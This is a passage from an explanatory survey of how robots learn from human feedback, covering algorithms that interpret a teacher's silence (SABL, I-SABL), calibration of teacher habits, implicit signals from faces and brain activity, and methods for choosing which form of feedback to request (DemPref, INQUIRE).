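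| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changed the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

The displays worked for both targets, but the developer must already know the true reward to use them. Training is more practical, though calculating regret seems to be tiring. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble focusing in the new game than those trained to calculate partial return. Even without training, people's choices in that game fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return.

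Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleporting, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how well each path was likely to turn out. The clearest effect was an unintended shift towards regret.

The training and question experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, after the researchers excluded many others for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the main question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. The results may not apply to less careful teachers.

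A more basic objection is that these methods may change what people express as well as how they express it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people turn their wishes into choices, not the wishes themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this, because the researchers told participants what to value. An owner has their own wishes, which no one else can look up. An owner trained to add up the rewards within each clip may approve one that ends with a glass sliding towards the edge of the table, even though they would normally have rejected it.

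The researchers cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. A developer who changes the question could therefore also ask some people the original question and examine the clips on which the two groups disagree.

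## Can an algorithm infer one teacher's feedback habits?

A robot that knows its owner's feedback habits can learn from silence as well as from praise and criticism. Silence signals a mistake if the owner praises good work and ignores mistakes, but it signals good work if the owner criticises mistakes and ignores good work. A designer who fixes the meaning of silence in advance will be wrong about one of these owners. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed letting the learner infer the habit from the feedback itself.

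### Four feedback strategies

They tested the idea with volunteers who taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) added studies with paid workers on Mechanical Turk in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

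The researchers sorted the sessions by feedback strategy, meaning when the teacher tends to reward, punish or stay silent. In the table, "praises" or "criticises" means the teacher responded that way more than half the time.

| Strategy | Correct actions | Incorrect actions | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praises | Criticises | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
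| Reward-focused | Praises | Stays silent | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Stays silent | Criticises | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Stays silent | Stays silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The Mechanical Turk figures combine sessions in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. They leave out sessions in which it got fewer than half of the situations right.

The volunteers were much more likely to be reward-focused, probably because the researchers had recruited many of them from dog-training groups. Rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is a common way to train dogs. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to teach the cartoon dog this way. The paid workers may have responded to more actions because they earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy. Changing the learner's appearance made no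 clear difference.

### How SABL interprets silence

SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, assumes that the teacher first judges whether an action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems correct, the teacher stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If it seems incorrect, the teacher stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise criticises it. This gives two formulas:

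probability of silence after a correct action = (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−

probability of silence after an incorrect action = ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

A reward-focused teacher with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 who misjudges one action in ten stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so silence is strong evidence of a mistake. For a balanced teacher, μ+ and μ− are equal, so silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions and gives no information about whether the action was correct.

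SABL starts by treating every action as equally likely to be the right one in a given situation. It takes the action it currently rates most likely to be right and waits for the teacher's response. Then it multiplies each action's probability of being right by the probability of that response if that action were right, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With four possible actions, the learner's belief in each one starts at 0.25. The table uses ε = 0.1 and shows the learner's belief, after a single response, in the action it took.

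| Response | Reward-focused teacher | Balanced teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Praise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Criticism | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The punishment-focused teacher has μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1. A teacher's strategy changes only the meaning of silence. Praise is nine times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, however often the teacher gives it. A single silence from the reward-focused teacher is weaker evidence of an error than one criticism, but two silences are stronger evidence.

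### How I-SABL works out the strategy

SABL must be given the teacher's strategy in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), has to infer both the strategy and the right actions, which is circular because finding either requires knowing the other. It can start with praise and criticism, because their meanings are known. If this explicit feedback has already shown which action is right in some situations, the algorithm can check how often the teacher stayed silent in them.

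I-SABL uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for estimating one unknown when it depends on another. After each new response, it goes through these steps:

1. It guesses the right action for every situation at random.
2. It assumes that the guesses are correct and calculates how well each combination of μ+ and μ− explains the teacher's responses so far. It keeps all the combinations, giving more weight to those that fit better.
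3. It uses these weights to calculate how much a silence should count for or against an action.
4. It gives each action in each situation a score and picks the action with the highest score as its new guess.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop changing.

The score in step 4 is:

score = log((1 − ε) ÷ ε) × (praises − criticisms) + weight of a silence × number of silences

With ε = 0.1, each praise adds 2.2 and each criticism subtracts 2.2. If the learner is sure the teacher is the reward-focused one above, each silence subtracts 1.5. For the punishment-focused teacher it adds 1.5, and for a balanced teacher it adds nothing. While the learner is unsure of the strategy, the weight of a silence is somewhere in between.

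A few well-understood situations can reveal a strong habit quickly. Suppose the learner considers only the three strategies in the last table, initially assigns them equal probability, and has already been told that one action is wrong. If the teacher stays silent after that action, the probability that the teacher is reward-focused rises from 33% to 75%. A second silence raises it to 94%. The learner can then use silences as evidence in all the other situations.

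### How the algorithms did with real teachers

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that score praise as +1 and criticism as −1, then choose the action with the highest average score. One ignores silence, as TAMER does, and the other counts it as zero. The dog learned the right action for all 12 situations in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the other two.

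This version of SABL assumed a balanced teacher and ignored silence, as the other algorithms did, so interpreting silence can't explain its advantage. Unlike them, it allowed for mistaken feedback. It also used only the teacher's last response to each action, so a teacher who pressed the wrong key could correct the mistake immediately, while the other algorithms added up all the responses. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

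The second study directly tests the interpretation of silence. The dog learned all 12 situations in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL did better only later. That makes sense if I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer the teacher's strategy.

This study suited I-SABL because teachers were reward-focused at the start of about three quarters of the sessions. Its advantage would probably be smaller with a group like the Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom responded to nearly everything. The study was also small, with 26 people who finished at least one session.

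Simulations show how much the strategy can matter. Simulated teachers taught a learner to reach one of 48 possible goals on a grid while avoiding certain obstacles. The table shows the average number of steps before the correct behaviour became the learner's best guess.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
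| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

I-SABL never did much worse than the version of SABL that was given the teacher's strategy. With the punishment-focused teacher, it needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the teacher responded less often as the learner improved and I-SABL counted each silence as approval. But these teachers behaved exactly as the algorithms assume, so the results are a best case.

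The rat game also makes a teacher's habit easy to infer, because it has only 12 situations, each with one right answer, and the dog's action doesn't affect where the next rat appears. Like the policy-shaping algorithm Advise, I-SABL learns each situation separately, which is impractical with camera images. Loftin and colleagues suggest training a neural network on the same formulas so that the learner can generalise, but didn't test this.

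I-SABL also assumes that the teacher never changes strategy. In the first volunteer study, teachers changed strategy between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant ignored mistakes from the start and began rewarding correct actions only at random once the dog had improved. Silence therefore suggested a mistake early in that session, but was much weaker evidence of one by the end.

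### Silence isn't always a verdict

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to whether the last action was right. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Some said they would hold back to make the robot more independent or to test whether it had learned the task. Others said they would leave it to explore, or stop because it seemed to have mastered the task. I-SABL would treat all these silences as evidence about the latest action.

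Instead of giving feedback, some participants wanted to add a sensor to the robot or remove some of the furniture from the room. Nobody in the study taught a robot, so these answers show what people think they would do. They still suggest that a teacher with only "good" and "bad" buttons may give no feedback because neither button expresses what the teacher wants to change.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. I-SABL is personal, but it assumes the same habit in every situation and at every stage. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, describe people changing how they teach as the robot's performance changes. A simple way to track such changes would be to give recent responses more weight when estimating the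 strategy, but each estimate would then use less data.

### Can people describe their own habits?

It would be easier to ask teachers about their habits than to infer them. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, tested whether people can describe how they teach. They measured five habits:

- **Frequency** is how often the teacher responds.
- **Delay** is how long a response takes.
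- **Strictness** is how good an action must be to earn praise.
- **Bias** is how much more the teacher praises or criticises than the robot's behaviour justifies.
- **Accuracy** is how often the response matches that of a program that knows the best action.

People pressed one button for good and another for bad while a robot arm tried to lower a cup over a small rolling robot that stayed in place. They then adjusted sliders until a simulated teacher seemed to behave as they had. The researchers analysed data from 22 participants.

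People's settings clearly matched their behaviour only for bias, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation for strictness was almost zero. Seven people thought they responded almost instantly, although everyone had some delay. A developer could therefore ask people whether they tend to praise or criticise, but should measure their reaction times and standards.

The habits that people described badly can greatly affect how well an agent learns. In a simulated taxi game, the researchers changed one habit at a time in a program that taught a TAMER-based agent. The agent learned less as the program became more lenient, and eventually couldn't learn the task. Bias made surprisingly little difference unless the program gave only praise, though its effect varied more in the first 250 of 2,000 rounds.

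A questionnaire about the teacher might help where direct questions about feedback habits fail. In *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in the atrium of a university building answered 28 questions about their personality, education, teaching style, teaching experience, trust in robots and experience with them. They then watched a simulated robot arm assemble a nut and prepare coffee, and rated it on a five-point scale every 30 actions. The researchers trained one model to predict the ratings from the robot's reward alone, and another to predict them from both the reward and the questionnaire answers.

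| Prediction | Reward only | Reward and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rating on the five-point scale | 32.6% | 55.8% |
| Positive or negative | 79.4% | 87.0% |

This result is weaker evidence for questionnaires than it looks, because the researchers split the 4,655 ratings at random, so nearly everyone whose ratings appeared in the test had also supplied ratings for training. With 46 people and 28 questions, a set of answers can identify the person who gave it. The model may have learned how each person rates robots without learning anything general about, say, people with teaching experience.

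The result is therefore good evidence that people have consistent rating habits that a model can learn from about 100 ratings each. It is much weaker evidence that a questionnaire can predict a newcomer's ratings, because the researchers didn't leave anyone out of training entirely. They also didn't use the predicted ratings to train a robot.

### Practising on a known goal

An algorithm can measure a teacher's habits more directly if it already knows what the teacher wants. This especially helps with estimating the rationality parameter β, because choices reveal only the product of β and reward. If a developer tells people which reward to aim for, β is the only unknown.

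Ghosal and colleagues used this approach to estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In their simulations, the teacher first gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions. The algorithm chose the β that made this feedback most likely, then used that β to learn a new reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

Many earlier algorithms set β to 1. Estimating it worked better, mainly because 1 was too high for unreliable teachers. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an owner accidentally picks the worse of two recordings whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 27% if β = 1, but less than 1% if β = 5. At β = 5, the algorithm therefore becomes almost certain that some other reward function is correct. If β is too low, the algorithm learns less from each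 good answer, but one mistake doesn't make it rule out the true reward function.

In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

A single number can't describe every habit, though. In the simulations, estimating β helped with teachers who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not with teachers who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so a value measured during practice didn't apply to the real task.

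When a teacher always errs in the same direction, their feedback needs to be corrected, and lowering β only makes the learner give it less weight. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) introduced MIND MELD to make this correction. It is meant for training in which the robot acts and a person supplies the right action at each moment, as in DAgger. For example, when a self-driving car starts to go off course, some people turn the wheel too far and others not far enough.

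*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), which builds on earlier work, learns a compact description of each person's style and uses it to convert their corrections into estimates of the right ones. If someone turns the wheel 10° whenever the right correction is 20°, the algorithm can learn to double that person's corrections. Learning the conversion requires practice drives for which the developer already knows the right steering. Ghosal and colleagues cite the paper's driving simulator as a setting where this kind of calibration works well.

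The robot can also help the person teach better. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot gave people feedback about their teaching in a driving simulator. Their demonstrations improved in two respects, and the robot then learned new tasks better.

Practice only works if the teacher can adopt someone else's goal. This is easy when the goal is to keep a car on the road, but it is harder for an owner to pretend to care only about the forks. The owner may also teach differently when their own daughter's safety is at stake. Ghosal and colleagues tested the value of a good estimate of β, and they acknowledge that it is still an open question how to get one in practice.

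### When the robot doesn't know which signal means "yes"

I-SABL and the calibration methods all assume that the learner can already tell praise from criticism. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a 2014 survey, describes an algorithm by Grizou and colleagues that works without this assumption. The teacher might use unfamiliar words that mean "correct" or "incorrect", or that name the right action. The learner estimates three things at the same time: the task, how the teacher gives feedback, and what each word means.

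A robot can learn a task and the meaning of its teacher's words together, because a wrong guess about the task makes the words inconsistent. Suppose a glass can go at the edge, in the middle or at the back of the table, and the robot knows that exactly one of these is right. The teacher says "ba" when the robot puts the glass at the edge or in the middle, and "du" when it puts the glass at the back. If the middle were right, "ba" would have to mean "yes" there and "no" at the edge. If the edge were right, it would be the reverse. Only the back gives each word a single meaning, so the robot learns that the glass goes there, that "ba" means "no" and that "du" means "yes".

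This method would fail with only two possible places. If the owner says "ba" at the edge and "du" at the back, either place could be right, because swapping the meanings of the words explains the responses equally well.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) extends the idea to complicated signals, such as a gesture or a tone of voice, and shows that learning can succeed under three assumptions. The signal must carry information about the reward. For a given reward, the signal must not depend on the situation or the action, so an owner's approving gesture looks much the same whichever glass prompted it. Finally, random actions must usually earn little reward.

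The third assumption lets the learner tell "yes" from "no". If random actions are mostly wrong, the signal that usually follows them probably means "no". The assumption is reasonable when only one spot on the table is right. But if the owner accepts any spot except the edge, most random actions earn approval. The learner could then mistake approval for disapproval and put every glass at the edge.

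The second assumption is a problem for brain-computer interfaces, in which a recording may reflect what the robot did as well as whether the person liked it. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that works even if the signal contains the action. They proved guarantees for it and tested it in large experiments built from labelled datasets, not with people teaching an agent.

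These methods need no practice session or labelled signals from the teacher. They rely instead on assumptions about the task, which a developer should check before using the methods.

### Faces and brain signals

People often react to a robot without meaning to teach it. Using these reactions would require no effort from the teacher, but a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

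*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to label facial expressions. The team recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the team knew which outcomes the viewers wanted. To keep viewers from performing for the camera, the team told them only that it was recording their reactions for research.

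A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's rewards from face and head movements. Its input didn't include the game itself, so the researchers could also apply it to people watching a robot sort drinks cans. The network could use recorded faces to infer which events were better, use live reactions to help an agent improve, and rank the sorting robot's attempts. The last two results came from early tests of whether the approach could work at all.

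Reading these faces is hard even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the taxi and other objects disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of event from the viewers' reactions. On average, they ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one did clearly better than chance, at about 78%. Cui and colleagues expect a network trained on one person's reactions to work better than a general one, but that would require paid viewing sessions for each new user.

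Using brain signals can avoid at least some of this personal calibration. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses the error-related potential, a brain response that occurs when a person notices a mistake and that scalp electrodes can record. The researchers used existing recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot, with labels for whether it had made an error. They trained a decoder on all but one person and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely better than chance.

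They then used the decoder to train a simulated arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward at each moment was 1 minus the decoded probability of an error, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. It succeeded 54% of the time with a hand-designed reward for following a good path, and never with only the success rewards and collision penalties.

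The researchers replayed the old recordings, so the 12 people never watched the simulated arm. The experiment shows that a noisy error signal can help an agent learn, but it doesn't show that brain signals reveal what someone thinks of a particular movement.

Explicit feedback could help calibrate the robot's reading of such reactions during ordinary use. If an owner frowns each time they press "bad", the robot can learn what that frown means and treat it as feedback when the owner's hands are full. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) describes a doctoral project on combining the two kinds of feedback, partly because the way people want to work with a robot can change even within one session.

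### Different habits or different wishes?

Two people can give different feedback because they teach differently or because they want different things. If only their teaching habits differ, the robot should interpret their feedback differently but behave the same way for both. If they want different things, it should behave differently for each.

Personalised reward models are designed for users with different values. One approach gives each user a latent variable, a short list of hidden numbers estimated from that user's answers. The reward model uses these numbers as an extra input, so the same chatbot response can earn a high reward for one user and a low reward for another. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts each user's choices from that user's rewards.

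The model learns from many users' choices which tastes tend to go together. If a new user picks the shorter of two answers several times, the model fits numbers to those choices and predicts that the user will like short answers on other topics too. A few choices from the new user may not be enough, even combined with many from other people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *PersRM-R1* that existing reward models struggle with individual preferences, especially when data are limited and topics vary. They propose a model that reasons about a user's preferences.

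A latent variable captures whatever makes a user's choices predictable, including habits. Suppose one user picks long answers because they want the detail, and another picks them because they skim and assume longer answers are more thorough. The model may infer the same value of the latent variable for both users and give them the same long answers. The second user would be better off with a short, accurate answer, but their choices alone don't reveal this.

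Methods that correct a teacher's habits can mistake preferences for errors. MIND MELD treats any departure from the known correct steering as an error, so it would treat a passenger's preference for gentle turns as a failure to turn far enough. In the CHARM study, people's ratings of the robot's behaviour as good, bad or neutral agreed with the robot's reward only 52% of the time on average. Fang and colleagues call this agreement the accuracy of the feedback. But they had told people to rely on their own judgement, and the reward came from other people's demonstrations, so some of the "inaccurate" ratings may have been sincere disagreements.

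Strictness is especially hard to classify. An owner who praises a glass in the middle of the table may be encouraging a beginner, or may think the middle is good enough. The robot should keep improving in the first case and stop in the second. Waiting may help, because an owner who is encouraging a beginner will probably raise their standards as the robot improves.

A developer can also look for situations in which everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the owner's partner never comments when the robot puts a glass near the edge. The partner may be reward-focused, or may not mind where the glass goes. Nobody wants the robot to drop forks on the floor, so the partner's response to a dropped fork can help show which explanation is right. With the numbers in the SABL example, a balanced teacher criticises a mistake 81% of the time and a reward-focused one 9%. If the partner complains about the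 fork but not the glass, they probably don't mind where the glass goes.

SABL itself couldn't draw that conclusion because its model doesn't allow for indifference. It assumes that every situation has one right action and that silence from a balanced teacher carries no information.

The fork test also assumes that the partner has the same habit in both situations, which may be false if they speak up only about things that break. Some differences can't be tested with a fork, because every available response could reflect either the partner's habit or what they want. Later proofs show that feedback alone isn't always enough to tell the two apart. When it isn't, the robot should ask before it corrects for a habit. Otherwise, an algorithm that has learned to double a passenger's steering will make 20° turns when the passenger really wants 10° turns, and the passenger would have to ask for 5°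 to get 10°.

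## Can the agent choose which form of feedback to ask for?

When a robot asks its owner a question, it can choose the form of the question as well as its content. To find out where the glasses should go, it could ask for a demonstration, show two recordings and ask which is better, or put a glass down and wait for approval. The best choice depends on how much the robot would learn from the answer and how much effort the owner would spend giving it.

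### What each form costs people

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested assumptions such as that picking one of two clips is easier than performing a task. Half of their 144 online workers worked with a simulated lunar lander that has to land upright between two flags, and the other half worked on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone answered five questions in each of four forms, then ranked the forms. The table shows the overall ranking for each task.

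| Form | Lunar lander | Rank | Captions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the craft with the keyboard | 1 | Type a caption | 3 |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two flights | 2 | Pick the better of two captions | 2 |
| Approve or reject | Give a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 3 | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 1 |
| Marking the best part | Select the best stretch of a flight | 4 | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption | 4 |

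In both tasks, people found marking the best part the most demanding, frustrating and needlessly complex form of feedback, and it took them the longest. In the lander task, people were less confident in their comparisons than in their demonstrations, and comparisons took longer, probably in part because people had two videos to watch.

Demonstrations were among the easiest forms of feedback to give, even though they allow by far the most possible answers. Koppol and colleagues had expected forms with more possible answers to be harder. They suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying a spacecraft doesn't consider every possible flight, just as someone captioning a photograph doesn't consider every word they know.

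Effort is hard to measure, though. While answering, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slow reactions are a standard sign of mental load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking parts of the photograph, even though they rated this the hardest form of feedback. The researchers suggest that slower tasks may have given people more chances to watch the circle. A developer who estimated effort from reaction times would rank the forms of feedback differently from one who relied on people's ratings.

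These rankings may not hold for other versions of the same forms. The lander has only four controls, so flying it is much easier than steering an arm with many joints. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category as marking the best part, but they tested only marking, so the study gives little evidence about corrections such as pushing a robot's arm. They also didn't train an agent on the answers, so we can't tell whether the easier forms produced better feedback.

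### What makes a question worth asking

Most algorithms that choose their own questions use expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − owner's uncertainty about the answer

The second term is the owner's uncertainty averaged over all the rewards the robot considers possible. Suppose the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to care only about the glasses or only about the forks. It can show the owner one of three pairs of recordings. When one recording is better in the respect the owner cares about, its reward is 2 points higher, and the owner answers according to the choice model with β = 1.

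| Pair of recordings | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| One table has better glasses and better forks | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| One table has better glasses, the other better forks | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

The robot should ask the third question because it can't predict the answer but the owner can give it fairly confidently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) shows that an older method called volume removal looks only for questions whose answers the robot can't predict and ignores whether a person can answer them. It therefore treats a choice between two identical recordings as a perfect question. A self-driving car using this method might also ask its passenger whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, a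 difference too small for the passenger to judge.

The difference also appeared when real people answered 15 questions chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen which question. Fifteen people did this for a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 for a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

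Two options can also be too different to compare. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out that a common version of the choice model favours pairs that are far apart, although people may have no common basis for comparing them. They model answers about such pairs as less reliable, so their algorithm picks pairs that are neither too similar nor too different.

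The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the owner's effort from each question's gain, and the robot stops when no remaining question has a positive result. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. Suppose the robot has only the third question, and the penalty is 0.3 bits per answer. The question is worth asking once, since the answer should provide 0.47 bits. After that, the robot is 88% sure of what the owner cares about, and asking again would provide only 0.21 bits, so it stops. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is the best one on average for the given penalties. Several answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone, so a series of questions can't be worthwhile if none of them is.

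### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues applied these ideas to two forms of feedback in DemPref, the algorithm that had trouble when its list of features was incomplete. The teacher first gives one or more demonstrations. The algorithm then chooses comparisons to settle what the demonstrations left unclear, and combines both using the choice model and Bayes' rule. In most of the experiments, the researchers set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a demonstration gives the robot a rough estimate of the reward without making that estimate too certain.

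They also prove that if the robot chooses its comparisons by information gain, collecting the demonstrations first gives it at least as much information as collecting them last. Collecting them first can help because the robot can use them to choose better questions. If the owner has already placed a glass well back from the edge, the robot can skip asking whether the glasses matter and ask how far back is far enough. If the set of feedback were fixed, the order wouldn't matter, because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order.

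The theorem assumes that the teacher would give the same demonstrations at any point. A real owner might notice from the robot's questions that it is confused about the forks, then demonstrate the forks with special care, so a late demonstration could be more useful than an early one. The theorem also assumes that the choice model describes demonstrations correctly, and it doesn't cover cases where the robot can choose among several kinds of question.

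A smaller gap in the argument appears when the robot asks more than one question. The proof relies on the robot picking the best question given what it knows, but picking the best next question every time doesn't always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how close this approach comes to the best possible series.

In practice, including a demonstration mattered more than its timing. With simulated teachers, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 in a robot arm task. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better than putting it later, but only slightly. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the robot arm, three worked less well than one. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations' lower quality, since good ones are harder to produce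 for an arm.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They trained one system with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 answers. They thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they preferred to use DemPref in future. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the robots that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. But people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use. This version still used volume removal and took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so people waited roughly 11 minutes in total.

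### How INQUIRE chooses among four forms

DemPref always uses its forms of feedback in the same order. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose each time among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approve-or-reject questions. To make the four forms comparable, the algorithm translates every answer into movements the teacher accepts and movements the teacher rejects.

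| Answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The demonstrated movement | Every other movement |
| Correction | The corrected movement | The robot's movement |
| Comparison | The chosen movement | The other movement |
| Approval | The robot's movement | Every other movement |
| Rejection | Every other movement | The robot's movement |

It then uses the same formula for all of them:

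probability of an answer = sum of exp(β × reward) over accepted movements ÷ the same sum over accepted and rejected movements

For each question, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It generates random movements that the robot could make from its current situation. It also keeps a set of guesses about the reward function.
2. For each form, it lists the questions it could ask about those movements and the possible answers.
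3. It calculates how likely each answer would be if each guess were correct, and uses this to find the expected information gain of every question.
4. It takes the best question in each form, divides its expected gain by the logarithm of that form's cost, and asks the question with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to all the earlier ones and adjusts each guess to make the full set of answers more likely. The average of the guesses is its current estimate of the reward function.

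The logarithm in step 4 greatly reduces the effect of cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approve-or-reject question. A demonstration therefore costs four times as much as an approve-or-reject question, but the algorithm prefers it if its expected information is more than about 1.9 times as high. If the demonstration is expected to provide 2 bits and the approve-or-reject question 0.9, the algorithm asks for the demonstration, although the approve-or-reject question would provide almost twice as much information per unit of cost.

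The result also depends on the unit of cost. If these costs were in minutes and a developer converted them to seconds, the demonstration would need only 1.2 times as much information. A cost of 1 would make the algorithm divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

### What INQUIRE asked for

The researchers tested INQUIRE in four simulations with 20 questions each. When it ignored costs, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in the lunar lander task it occasionally asked for another demonstration. This is much the same order as DemPref's, but it wasn't built into INQUIRE. In a task where demonstrations weren't available, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after that.

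When INQUIRE took into account the effort each type of question required of the teacher, it asked more approve-or-reject questions. It asked them at the start in one task, in the middle in another, and throughout in the lunar lander task. This variation in timing would have been hard to match with a fixed schedule.

On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than both DemPref and robots that used only one form of feedback. The comparison with DemPref isn't entirely fair, because DemPref started with three demonstrations and used volume removal to choose its comparisons. The comparison with the single-form robots is clearer evidence that choosing among forms helped.

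The advantage of choosing among forms of feedback was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. An owner who has shown the robot how to lay a particular table would probably lay it the same way again, so the robot would learn almost nothing from a second demonstration. It can still learn something new from comparisons, for example by asking the owner to compare two slightly wrong ways of laying the table. If the robot faces a new table each time, further demonstrations stay useful, and choosing among forms matters less.

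All these results come from a simulated teacher who always gives the best available answer. The algorithm also uses the same high β for every form of feedback, so if an owner struggles to steer the arm, it will overestimate how much it would learn from a demonstration. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend a separate β for each form, partly because mistakes have different effects. A clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, but an accidental thumbs-down is the opposite of what the owner meant.

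Approvals could mislead the agent even when the owner makes no mistakes. INQUIRE's formula treats an approved movement exactly as if the owner had demonstrated it. If an owner gives a thumbs-up because the glasses are far enough from the edge, the approval would count as a claim that no other position could be better.

The researchers also assumed the costs, which they present only as an example. They give demonstrations the highest cost in every task where the robot can ask for them, including the lunar lander. Koppol and colleagues found that people demonstrated lunar landings faster than they compared them, and liked demonstrating best. Participants reacted more slowly to the pink circle while flying than while approving or rejecting flights, so demonstrations may deserve a higher cost than approve-or-reject questions. But the study doesn't support giving a demonstration twice the cost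 of a comparison. The order could easily be different with a real robot arm, so a developer should time a few people using each form before setting the costs.

### Allowing for questions that people don't answer

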